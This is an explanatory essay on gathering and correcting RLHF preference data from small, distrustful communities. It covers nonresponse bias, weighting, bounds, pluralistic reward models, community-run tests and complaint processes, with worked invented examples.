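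Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that lasting strain may also change which answers annotators prefer, perhaps towards ones that offer immediate emotional validation. Annotators who share the same bad conditions may all shift the same way. If so, collecting more of their choices won't fix the problem, because only random shifts tend to cancel out.

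This is still a hypothesis, though there is a plan to test it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured this effect, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. A developer can check for it with little extra work by randomising the order of the comparisons and seeing whether choices change late in a session or after upsetting items. Whatever the result, the developer should offer breaks and short sessions.

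The consent form should promise that people can skip items, but skipping can distort the results. Suppose 60 of 100 people would reject an answer because it contains a slur, and 40 would accept it. If half of those 60 skip the item because they can't bear to read it, and everyone else responds, the developer will record 30 rejections and 40 acceptances. Acceptance will appear to be 57% when it is actually 40%.

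The developer should report skips alongside choices and investigate any item that many people skip, even if those who answered it agree. A short, optional list of reasons for skipping would help, including "too upsetting", "I don't know enough" and "outsiders shouldn't ask about this". If people keep choosing the last reason, the developer should withdraw the question and take it to the community body that approved the project.

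## Measuring and correcting bias in the sample

A developer can ask good questions, get honest answers and still misread a community, because the people who finish the task may have different preferences from those who don't. This error is called nonresponse bias. Low participation alone doesn't cause it. If people's reasons for staying away had nothing to do with the answers they would have given, the 18% who finished in the invented example would represent the rest fairly well.

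The size of the bias depends on how strongly a person's answer goes together with their chance of taking part:

bias ≈ (covariance of response probability and answer) ÷ (average response probability)

The response probability is the chance that someone finishes the task if invited. Covariance measures whether two things rise and fall together, and here it is negative when the people least likely to finish are the most likely to give a certain answer. The bias is approximately this covariance divided by the average response probability, so the same covariance produces more bias when a smaller share of the people invited take part.

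### A reversed majority

Suppose the 2,000 adults in the invented example are representative of their community, and that 40% are willing to deal with the developer and 60% are wary of it. One comparison is about whether a model should refer a user in trouble to a community organisation or to a government agency.

| | Invited | Finished | Share choosing the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 800 | 288 (36%) | 40% |
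| Wary | 1,200 | 72 (6%) | 80% |
| All who finished | | 360 | 48% |
| All who were invited | 2,000 | | 64% |

Nearly two-thirds of the community would choose the organisation, but a narrow majority of the people who finished chose the agency. A developer that trained its model on these 360 choices would teach it to favour the agency, contrary to what most of the community prefers.

The formula gives the same result. The average response probability is 0.18. Multiplying each group's share of the community by its response probability and its support for the organisation, and adding the two results, gives 0.0864. Then:

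covariance = 0.0864 − (0.18 × 0.64) = −0.0288

bias = −0.0288 ÷ 0.18 = −0.16, or 16 percentage points too low

All 360 people may have answered carefully and sincerely, so repeated questions and attention tests would reveal nothing wrong.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

If the developer invited 20,000 people and they behaved the same way, 3,600 would finish and 48% of them would choose the organisation. The usual margin of error would shrink from about 5 percentage points to 1.6, making the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

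Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the covariance formula to show what a bigger sample can and can't do:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers (largest when they split evenly), and ρ is the correlation between being in the data and giving a certain answer. In the example, ρ is −0.156, the square root is 2.13 and σ is 0.48, so their product is −0.16. The developer can't work out ρ from its own data, since everyone in the data took part.

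Meng also derives an effective sample size, the number of people in a truly random sample that would typically be as far off:

effective sample size ≈ (f ÷ (1 − f)) × (1 ÷ ρ²)

For the invented example, this comes to 9. The developer would have learned as much about this question from nine people picked at random, if all nine had answered.

Much smaller correlations greatly reduce a sample's accuracy when the population is large. Meng guesses that polls in the last weeks of the 2016 US presidential election reached about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If Donald Trump's supporters were a tenth of a percentage point less likely to respond than other people, those 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as 400 answers from a random sample.

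The problem continued in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines a survey of 60,000 Americans whose organisers matched the sample to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The survey still underestimated Trump's vote. Its state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but they predicted his vote only as accurately as random samples of 12 to 22 people would have. Part of the error arose because the samples included adults who didn't vote, but most of it remained after Chooi accounted for that.

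Surveys about Covid-19 vaccination are a particularly good test of sample bias because health authorities had counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official count in May 2021.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate of adults with a first dose |
|---|---|---|
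| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4 points |

At one point, the 250,000 answers collected through Facebook were less informative than answers from 10 randomly chosen people. The smallest survey did best because its panel company had recruited more carefully, finding members by post and giving tablets to those without internet access. Small surveys aren't automatically better, though. Two of the three others that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

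Survey estimates of vaccination in India and Germany had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that an Indian survey with a median of 25,000 answers was off by 37% on average, while one with 2,700 was off by 14%. Von Glasenapp's *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found that 29 of 34 German surveys of people aged 18 to 59 differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and 24 of those 29 were too high.

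These studies apply to preference data only by analogy. There is also no official count of how many people want a chatbot to mention a community organisation, so a developer has nothing to check its 48% against. It could add a question for which the community-wide figure is public, such as whether the person voted in the last tribal election. If 80% of participants say they did and turnout was 45%, the sample is probably skewed in other ways too, although some people claim to have voted when they haven't.

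A developer reduces bias more by recruiting wary people than by simply recruiting more people. If better terms raised the share of wary people who finish from 6% to 12%, there would be 72 more participants and the sample would show 53% support for the organisation. That would still understate support, but it would identify the majority correctly. Bias is also easier to reduce in small communities, where a developer can hope to hear from most members. If 60% of the community finished instead of 18%, and ρ stayed the same, the error would fall from 16 points to about 6.

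### Weighting the answers

Weighting means counting some people's answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If women make up half of the community but 65% of those who finished, each woman's answers get a weight of 0.77 and each man's get 1.43.

In the invented example, weighting by age and sex would not correct the estimate if wariness is equally common among men and women, young and old. Support for the organisation would be 48% in every group, so the weighted average would also be 48%, rather than 64%. The developer could then truthfully describe its sample as representative by age and sex, and readers might find the result more persuasive even though it would be no more accurate.

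*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains that weighting and more elaborate statistical models remove bias only if the recorded traits fully account for who takes part. The Household Pulse survey weighted its answers by age, sex, education and race, and was still off by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance was part of the reason, since it affected both vaccination and willingness to answer surveys.

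Von Glasenapp found that ordinary weights still generally improved the German estimates. But a developer working with a wary community already has good reason to think that trust affects who takes part, so it should try to weight by trust.

In the example, willing people make up 40% of the community and 80% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Wary people make up 60% of the community and 20% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 3. Then:

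weighted share = (288 × 0.5 × 40% + 72 × 3 × 80%) ÷ (288 × 0.5 + 72 × 3) = 64%

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 72 people now supply 60% of the result. A standard formula, which Bradley and colleagues also use, measures the loss:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. Both are 1 here, so the effective sample falls from 360 to 180 and the margin of error grows to about 7 points. The figure of 180 reflects only the loss of precision, whereas Meng's figure of 9 also reflects the bias. If the weights are right, they remove that bias and raise the effective sample from 9 to 180.

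The developer can't get those weights from its own data, in which only 20% of people are wary. It needs an outside estimate of the true share, perhaps from a survey with exactly the same question, run by a body that the community trusts. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. If 45% of the community were wary instead of 60%, the weighted result would be 58%. The organisation would keep its majority as long as more than a quarter of people were wary.

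A more serious worry is that the 72 wary people who finished may not resemble the 1,128 who didn't. They might be the least wary, or the most in need of money. Weighting counts each of their answers three times, on the assumption that the others would have said the same. If some people would refuse to deal with the developer on any terms, nobody in the sample can represent them.

The developer also has to decide which population the sample should match. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted a survey of AI users to match AI users in general, because matching them to all adults would have shifted the sample towards people who don't use AI. A developer that wants to know what its current users in a community prefer should likewise match the sample to those users. But if people avoid the chatbot because it serves them badly, matching current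 users would leave out the people the project is meant to help. The developer should agree on the population with the community before looking at the results, since it could otherwise pick whichever one gives the answer it prefers.

### Weighting the training data

Survey weights can correct the percentages in a report without changing what a model learns. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple way to use them in training. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies the annotations of underrepresented groups until the dataset matches the population.

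The method starts with the usual weight, population share divided by sample share. It multiplies all the weights by the same constant to bring them close to whole numbers, then rounds them. An annotation with a final weight of 1 stays as it is, and one with a weight of 2 gets one extra copy.

In the invented example, the developer would double the weights of 0.5 and 3 to get 1 and 6. It would then include one record of each willing person's choice and six of each wary person's, giving 288 + 432 = 720 records, of which 64% favour the organisation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is 0.08 in favour of the agency for the original choices and 0.58 in favour of the organisation once the copies are added.

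Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation with 3,000 English tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech. The simulated population had equal numbers of two types of annotator. For each tweet, they set type A's probability of calling it offensive 5 to 30 percentage points below the share of real annotators who had done so, and type B's 5 to 30 points above it.

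They then built four training sets:

| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on each set and measured its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of people who found a tweet offensive. Calibration was worse with the skewed sets than with representative data, and it got worse the more the two types of annotator differed. With PAIR, calibration stayed close to the level reached with representative data.

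F1, a common measure of how well a model finds offensive tweets without flagging harmless ones, hardly differed between the four. F1 depends only on the model's final yes or no, so if the estimated chance that a tweet is offensive falls from 80% to 65% because too few type B people labelled it, the model still classes it as offensive and the score doesn't change. A developer that checks only how often its reward model picks the winning answer could miss the same kind of bias in the gap between the two answers' scores, and the size of that gap matters when the scores are used to train a chatbot.

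PAIR didn't clearly help with hate speech, which was only 16.7% of the labels. Results were unstable, and for some sizes of disagreement even the representative data gave worse calibration than the skewed data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of their simulation. PAIR did help when they looked only at tweets on which people were closely divided. Still, the problems a small community reports may be rare in a general dataset, so a developer shouldn't count on copying to fix them.

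The simulation was also a favourable test, because an annotator's type was the only source of the disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's type. They acknowledge that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits are related to people's answers. Copying also adds no new opinions, and one careless person among the 72 would count six times as much as one among the 288.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used real preference data from PRISM to train small Llama models to suit the American public. Sortition means choosing people by lot, within quotas, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies. The researchers trained one model on the choices of a panel of 145 PRISM participants who roughly matched American adults on seven traits, including religion, education and age. They trained another on the choices of all 1,394 participants,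 each weighted by their chance of selection for such a panel, and a third on everyone's choices without weights.

An AI judge ranked the models' answers using the 75 rules from Collective Constitutional AI. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance. The panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

The gap between those figures is odd, because Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted training objective equals the average over all the panels the lottery could draw. They drew only one panel, so part of its success may be luck. Because the panel's dataset was smaller, training also repeated each comparison more often, although the ranking held when they trained the panel model for less time. Only 56 of the 145 people were in the United States. The result mildly supports balancing a sample, but trust in developers was not one of the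 seven traits, and PRISM never included people who refuse to join paid panels.

A large recent project has the same limitation. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 papers to rate research ideas from AI models. 6,749 scientists took part, and the researchers trained a reward model on their ratings. As a careful developer should, they compared participants with non-participants, found no systematic difference in any trait they had on record, and checked that weighting by the chance of responding barely changed their main results. But they had no record of how scientists who ignored the invitation felt about AI, so these checks could have missed it if the most hostile ones didn't respond.

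### Reporting bounds

A developer can report the full range of possible results without assuming anything about the people who didn't finish. In the invented example, 360 of the 2,000 people invited finished, and 48% of those 360 chose the organisation. Support among everyone invited is therefore between 8.6%, if none of the other 1,640 would choose it, and 90.6%, if all of them would.

lower bound = 0.18 × 48% = 8.6%

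upper bound = 8.6% + 82% = 90.6%

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to publish the uncertainty that comes from nonresponse. Their example is a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024, in which about 1.4% of the people called took part. Trump had 54.4% among decided voters, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, they estimate his support at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. They add that weighting by background traits can't narrow this range unless the pollster assumes something about the nonrespondents.

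A pollster could fairly object that the range exaggerates the danger, because real election polls are never off by 49 points. Dominitz and Manski accept that pollsters often know something about the missing voters, and show how to use that knowledge. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of the missing voters favoured Trump reduces the margin to about 20 points. Assuming instead that support for him was up to 10 points lower among the missing voters than among the people who answered reduces it to about 5.

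The developer could assume that the missing people's support for the organisation lies between that of the willing participants (40%) and that of the wary ones (80%). The bounds would then be 41% and 74%, which still doesn't settle which side has the majority. The organisation has a majority if just over half of the 1,640 missing people would choose it. A community council can discuss whether that is likely, and its members may have a better idea than the developer.

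Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, also estimate a bound on how badly a trained model could perform on a whole population when its developers know only some of the reasons people ended up in the training data. They tested the method on medical records. The method still needs information on the remaining reasons for the people in the data, along with population averages, so it can't help a developer with no measure of trust. It also assumes that every kind of person had some chance of being included.

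### Following up people who didn't take part

The most direct way to narrow the bounds is to ask some of the people who did not take part. The developer picks a small random group of them and puts much more effort into getting an answer from each one, for example by arranging a visit from a community organisation, offering better pay and asking only one question.

Suppose it picks 160 of the 1,640 and all of them answer. In the invented example, about 108 (67.5%) would choose the organisation. The developer then combines the two groups according to their shares of the people invited:

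0.18 × 48% + 0.82 × 67.5% = 64%

This recovers the right answer, with a margin of error of about 6 points, without asking anyone how much they trust the developer. If only half of the 160 answered, the follow-up would still narrow the no-assumption bounds from 82 points wide to about 41, before allowing for sampling error.

But the people who answer a follow-up may still differ from those who never do. Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data*, analyse a postal survey about the 2020 US election sent to 8,000 addresses. Of the people who answered the first mailing, 87.9% said they had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only after further mailings. Official turnout was 66.4%, which implies that only 42.4% of those who never answered had voted. Some people probably claimed falsely to have voted, so the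 real gap between those who answered and those who didn't may be smaller. Even so, including the late answers brought the survey's estimate only slightly closer to official turnout.

Li and colleagues correct for this by assuming that voting had the same effect on people's willingness to answer at the first request as at the second. Their estimates come very close to official turnout, but they note that nobody can test the assumption with the survey's own data. A developer can still use the general idea by recording how many attempts each answer took. If support for the organisation is higher among people who answered on the third attempt than among those who answered on the first, it is probably higher still among people who never answered.

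Other clues about nonrespondents cost less to collect. A developer that randomly varied its payments can check whether people who joined only for the larger sum answered differently. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses participants' ratings of the interview itself to estimate the views of people who didn't respond, and applies the method to questions about trust in the news media and in vote counting. The developer could likewise ask participants how they liked the task, though some may say they enjoyed it to be polite.

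Past errors can also help correct a sample if the true answer later became known. Chooi used the 2016 survey's errors to correct the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state results from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years. Developers have no equivalent of an election result to check preference data against, so a good follow-up is the nearest substitute.

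Following up with people who declined also conflicts with respecting their refusal. The developer should not contact anyone who asked it not to, and should make only one attempt to reach the others, which the original invitation should have mentioned. Recruiters can less intrusively ask one optional question when someone declines. They can ask permission to count the answer only in the totals, so that the developer doesn't train a model on the views of someone who refused to allow it.

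### The privacy cost of better weights

The traits most useful for correcting a sample are often the ones people have most reason to keep private. Bradley and colleagues note that the Household Pulse survey could not weight by political preference because US census agencies may not ask about it. Few people would want to change that rule to improve a vaccine estimate.

Asking people about trust produces a list of those who distrust a powerful company, and perhaps the government as well. Even if the developer deletes the question from the data, the weights can still reveal who those people are. In the invented example, anyone with a weight of 3 is wary, and with PAIR, anyone whose choice appears six times is wary. Eckman and colleagues warn that releasing either the weights or the traits used to calculate them may breach confidentiality.

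Wary people may also hide their distrust when answering the trust question. Suppose half of them say they are willing to deal with the developer, both in the project and in the outside survey that supplies the population figure. The weighted result would then be 55% instead of 64%, which is still too low but closer to the true figure than 48%.

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
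|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by age and sex | Census figures | Does nothing if wariness is unrelated to either | Low, except in very small groups |
| Weighting by a trust question | An outside estimate of how many people are wary | Assumes wary participants resemble wary people who stayed away | High, because it labels each person |
| Following up a random subsample | Time, money and a partner people will talk to | The most distrustful may refuse again | Moderate, because someone must keep contact details for non-participants |
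| Reporting bounds | Only the number invited and the answers | Often too wide to settle anything | None beyond the original data |

A community organisation can reduce the drawbacks of the trust question by holding the answers and calculating the weighted totals itself. Training is harder, because the developer needs a weight for every record. The organisation could train the reward model too, or it could draw a balanced sample and share only that. In the example, it would keep all 72 wary people and pick 48 of the willing ones at random, so that 60% of the sample is wary. Every record would then count equally and none would carry a label, but the sample would be only 120 people, compared with an effective sample size of 180 with weighting.

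Most projects should start with the follow-up, since it tests the assumption the other remedies depend on and doesn't require anyone to declare their distrust. The developer should report the bounds whether or not it manages a follow-up. If it uses weights, it should publish the unweighted 48% next to the weighted 64% and explain where its estimate of the wary share came from, so people in the community can object if the estimate looks wrong.

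## Training on a small group's data and showing what changed

A developer can recruit well, correct its sample and still produce a model that treats the community exactly as before. In the invented example, 64% of the community would rather a chatbot referred someone in trouble to a community organisation than to a government agency. Suppose each of the 360 participants made 20 comparisons of this kind, and the developer put the resulting 7,200 records into a general pool of 240,000. The community then supplied 3% of the pool. If 30% of everyone else's choices favour the organisation:

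pooled share = (0.97 × 30%) + (0.03 × 64%) = 31%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap between the two answers is the natural logarithm of 31/69, or −0.80. Without the community's records it would have been −0.85, and on the community's records alone it would be +0.58. Correcting the sample also made almost no difference, since the gap would have been −0.82 with the uncorrected figure of 48%.

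The next stage of training makes the minority's preference harder still to see. Developers usually reward high scores while penalising the chatbot for straying from its starting version. In theory, the best trade-off is:

chance of an answer ∝ chance in the starting version × exp(score ÷ β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting version gave both answers equally often and β were 1, the chatbot would recommend the organisation 31% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would do so about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 2 in 10,000 if the community had never taken part.

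This dilution happens only where other annotators compared similar answers. If nobody else had judged answers about traditional remedies, the community's comparisons on the grandmother's cough would be nearly the only evidence, and the reward model could learn a lot from them. A developer should therefore check the community's share of the records for each topic.

Counting the community's records more heavily could bring the two answers level, but each record would have to count about 46 times. The chatbot would then change for everyone, including the 70% who prefer the agency.

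Pooling preference data is a decision about whose preferences count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors as following "an implicit aggregation rule" rather than society's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for ranking three or more options by votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly cover reward models. It concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, which is plausible even without the theorem.

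### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must be wrong about a group by at least a certain amount. That minimum rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls. They proposed keeping the groups apart:

1. The developer guesses which group each annotator belongs to and trains a reward model on each group's choices.
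2. It moves each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats this until the groups settle.
3. The chatbot writes answers, and every reward model scores them.
4. Training raises the average score from whichever group's is lowest, then checks again which group that is.

In one test by Chakraborty and colleagues, most simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. A small model trained with a single reward model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. The researchers report that MaxMin outperformed earlier methods.

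The method compares scores between groups, which is awkward because scores have no fixed zero. Somebody has to pick a common one. In the invented example, if zero is midway between the two answers for each group, MaxMin has the chatbot recommend the organisation 50% of the time. If zero is each group's favourite answer, the figure is 40%. (Both figures leave out the penalty for straying.)

Either way, the chatbot would recommend the organisation to some users and the agency to others more or less at random, which serves nobody well. MaxMin makes more sense when a third answer suits both groups. For example, the chatbot could name both places and explain what each does with a person's details.

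A small group also provides little data for training its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes, and MaxMin came near parity with the majority only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Uncertainty in the scores shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records, so that uncertainty would be nearly six times as large with 7,200 records as with 240,000.

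Their alternative assumes that groups have a good deal in common:

score for a group = (its weight on trait 1 × trait 1) + (its weight on trait 2 × trait 2) + …

The model learns the traits from everybody's records, and only the weights differ between groups. In the invented example, both groups presumably want a phone number that works, so the model can learn to recognise one from the whole pool. The community's 7,200 records are then needed mainly to estimate how much each trait matters to that community. In practice, the traits are unnamed columns of numbers.

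The researchers compared the two methods on film reviews and on school mathematics. The table shows how often the minority would prefer each model's answer to one from a model trained on the minority's and majority's true scores. A figure of 50% would mean the model was as good as the one trained on true scores.

| Minority's share of the data | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
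|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues advertise a gain of "up to 20%", which is the 20-point difference in mathematics when the minority's share of the data was 5%. Part of that gain may come from an unusually bad MaxMin run, because MaxMin did much worse at 5% than at 1% despite having more minority data. MaxMin did better at mathematics once the minority's share reached 15%.

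A community that supplies 3% of the data is in the range where SharedRep looks most useful. But SharedRep was tested with formulas in place of human annotators. In the film test, the majority's formula rewarded brevity, and the minority's gave 70% of the weight to positive text and 30% to brevity, so the groups shared a trait by design. The method may help less if a community values something that the rest of the data gives no evidence about.

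Later work has the same weakness. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Giving each cluster of raters its own reward model raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. They call two of the groups minorities, but each of the three had 20 raters. The single reward model they started from was also less accurate than chance. The experiment supports modelling conflicting preferences separately, but it can't show what happens to a small group.

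Even with fair reward models, the reinforcement learning step can favour the majority. A common procedure compares each new answer's score with those of other answers to the same request. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) instead compare each score with the same preference group's past average, so a group that is hard to please still gives a useful signal. The researchers, who work at Apple, tested this by having a model pick which of four films a person watched next. Accuracy rose from 63.8% to 65.8%.

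### Who decides the groups

SharedRep assumes that the developer knows every annotator's group and that nobody belongs to two. MaxMin can infer groups from people's choices. In one of its tests, the Apple team grouped book reviewers by the star rating they gave. None of these methods gives a queer Navajo annotator a say in which group her answers count towards. She may have to choose between the two identities when groups come from a form, and software that infers groups will put her in an unnamed cluster that no council or organisation can speak for.

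People within the same demographic group also disagree with each other. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related subjects from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Black participants gave significantly higher ratings for emotional awareness than White participants. But agreement on whether an answer was toxic was only 0.44 among Black raters and 0.35 among White raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. A single reward model for Black users would therefore repeat the pooling problem on a smaller scale.

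The same study gives some reason to keep disagreement in the data. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than models trained on majority verdicts. But the full set of ratings was about three times as large as the set of verdicts, which may explain some of the improvement. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a community got what it asked for.

Training for the worst-served group gives a lot of influence to any set of people counted as a group. People who want a chatbot to use slurs, for example, will always be badly served by a polite one, so if they counted as a group, training would keep pushing the model towards what they want. The choice of groups therefore can't be left to software. The community's representatives and the developer should agree on the groups and publish the list. Each participant should then choose, topic by topic, which groups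 their answers count towards. If someone picks two, the developer can count the answer as half a record in each group or a full record in both, but it should say which. It should report results for people in both groups only if there are enough of them that no individual could be identified.

Serving groups differently also requires information about who is using the chatbot. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* would have models learn what each user wants. This avoids averaging, but a company builds up a record of each user's tastes. A wary community may reasonably prefer a chatbot that asks, "Would you rather contact a community group or a government service?" The person can then decide how much to reveal.

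### Following a rule from participant to model

A written rule can work however few people proposed it, and it leaves a trail that people can check. For the invented example, the trail might look like this:

| Stage | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| Remark | A participant says agencies pass people's addresses to the police |
| Draft | "If a user may have reason to avoid the authorities, name a community organisation too" |
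| Vote | 212 of 260 people accept the draft |
| Decision | The developer adopts it, except in medical emergencies, and gives its reason |
| Test | On 50 new questions, the chatbot names an organisation 9 times before training and 41 times after |

With comparisons, the developer can show which records it used but can't easily show which of them changed an answer.

OpenAI has published a collection of criteria that comes close to such a trail. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rank answers to sensitive questions, rate suggested criteria for a good answer and write their own criteria. After cleaning the data, they published the full set of around 15,000 criteria for 986 questions, along with a condensed set that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per question.

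Because both sets are public, anyone can see what the condensing removed. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes a request for relevant Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The condensed set drops both but keeps a request for simple analogies. The researchers warn that the condensed set "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". Nobody else rated the criteria that participants wrote, so an unusual idea had no chance to win support. A community project could fix this with a second round of rating.

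The criteria captured part of what people wanted. In a follow-up with new answers, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The last row of the table matters most, because a developer can adopt a rule that the model then doesn't follow.

### Tests that the community runs

The fairest test compares two versions of the model that differ only in whether the developer used the community's data. A developer who instead compared the new model with last year's would attribute every other improvement made since to the community's data. In the pooled example, comparing the two versions would show that the 7,200 records had no effect on the model.

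Community members should write the test questions and keep some of them from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. The judges should include people who didn't supply the data, and they shouldn't know which version wrote which answer. They should also be able to say that they see no difference. If 100 judgements favour one version or the other, chance alone would produce a split of 60 to 40 or wider about 6% of the time, so a small panel can detect only large changes. The developer should also run its usual tests to check whether the new version is worse for anyone else.

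Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, reports a test of this kind in Montréal. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped build a dataset of 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. The project trained an image generator on these comparisons, and residents then compared its pictures with those from the original generator. They favoured the new version 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times.

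A company could truthfully announce that 70% of the judgements with a preference favoured its new model, even though two-thirds of all judgements found no improvement. Mushkani treats the neutral answers as a reason for further discussion instead of assigning them to one side. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a related doubt about what a combined preference measures when people find several of a chatbot's answers acceptable.

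Asking participants to come back is feasible. In the *CoVal* follow-up, 685 of the original participants returned to judge new answers. A wary community, however, might want its own organisation to run the sessions.

### Reporting what was adopted and rejected

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the best-documented attempt by a large developer to change its rules after asking the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 questions. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

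OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the rules and tested whether the changes brought the ranking closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals.

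LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support, it refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

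OpenAI published its refusals with reasons, which is more than most developers have done, and it also released the data. Its explanation for refusing tailored political content is also fair, because participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider how millions of them might affect an election.

A wary community would still find gaps. OpenAI chose the questions, required participants to read English, and did not check its final proposals with them. It acknowledges these limits, and that the model doing the ranking had itself learned from human preference data. The 80% average could also hide low agreement within a small community. If a community made up 3% of participants and agreed with the rules only 40% of the time, while everyone else agreed 81% of the time, the average would still be about 80%. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing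 in exercises like this one. Reporting agreement by group, where groups are large enough, would make the next one far more useful to small communities.

A report to a community should list every proposal and whether the developer adopted, changed, postponed or rejected it, with a reason and a date. It should also identify the changes the developer had already planned, since otherwise the developer can claim to have listened when it did nothing new.

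### A way to complain

Tests cover only the problems people thought of beforehand. Mushkani's proposals for city governments add audits, a way for residents to seek redress, and a duty to reconsider a system periodically. A project collecting preference data needs similar measures, because each new model may lose what the last one learned.

People should be able to complain through a community organisation, without creating an account or giving the developer their name. A useful complaint includes the question, the answer, the date and the model version, with private details removed. The developer should try the question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If a fault appears in one answer out of ten, trying the question 20 times instead of once cuts the chance of missing the fault from 90% to about 12%.

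Some complaints will show that the model is breaking a rule the developer has adopted, and the contract should set a deadline for fixing these faults. Others will be requests for a new rule, which the community has to discuss first. The community can add the questions from confirmed complaints to its tests, so that the developer has to run them before every release. If the two sides can't agree on whether a fault exists, somebody outside the company should decide.

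### Whether participation is for show

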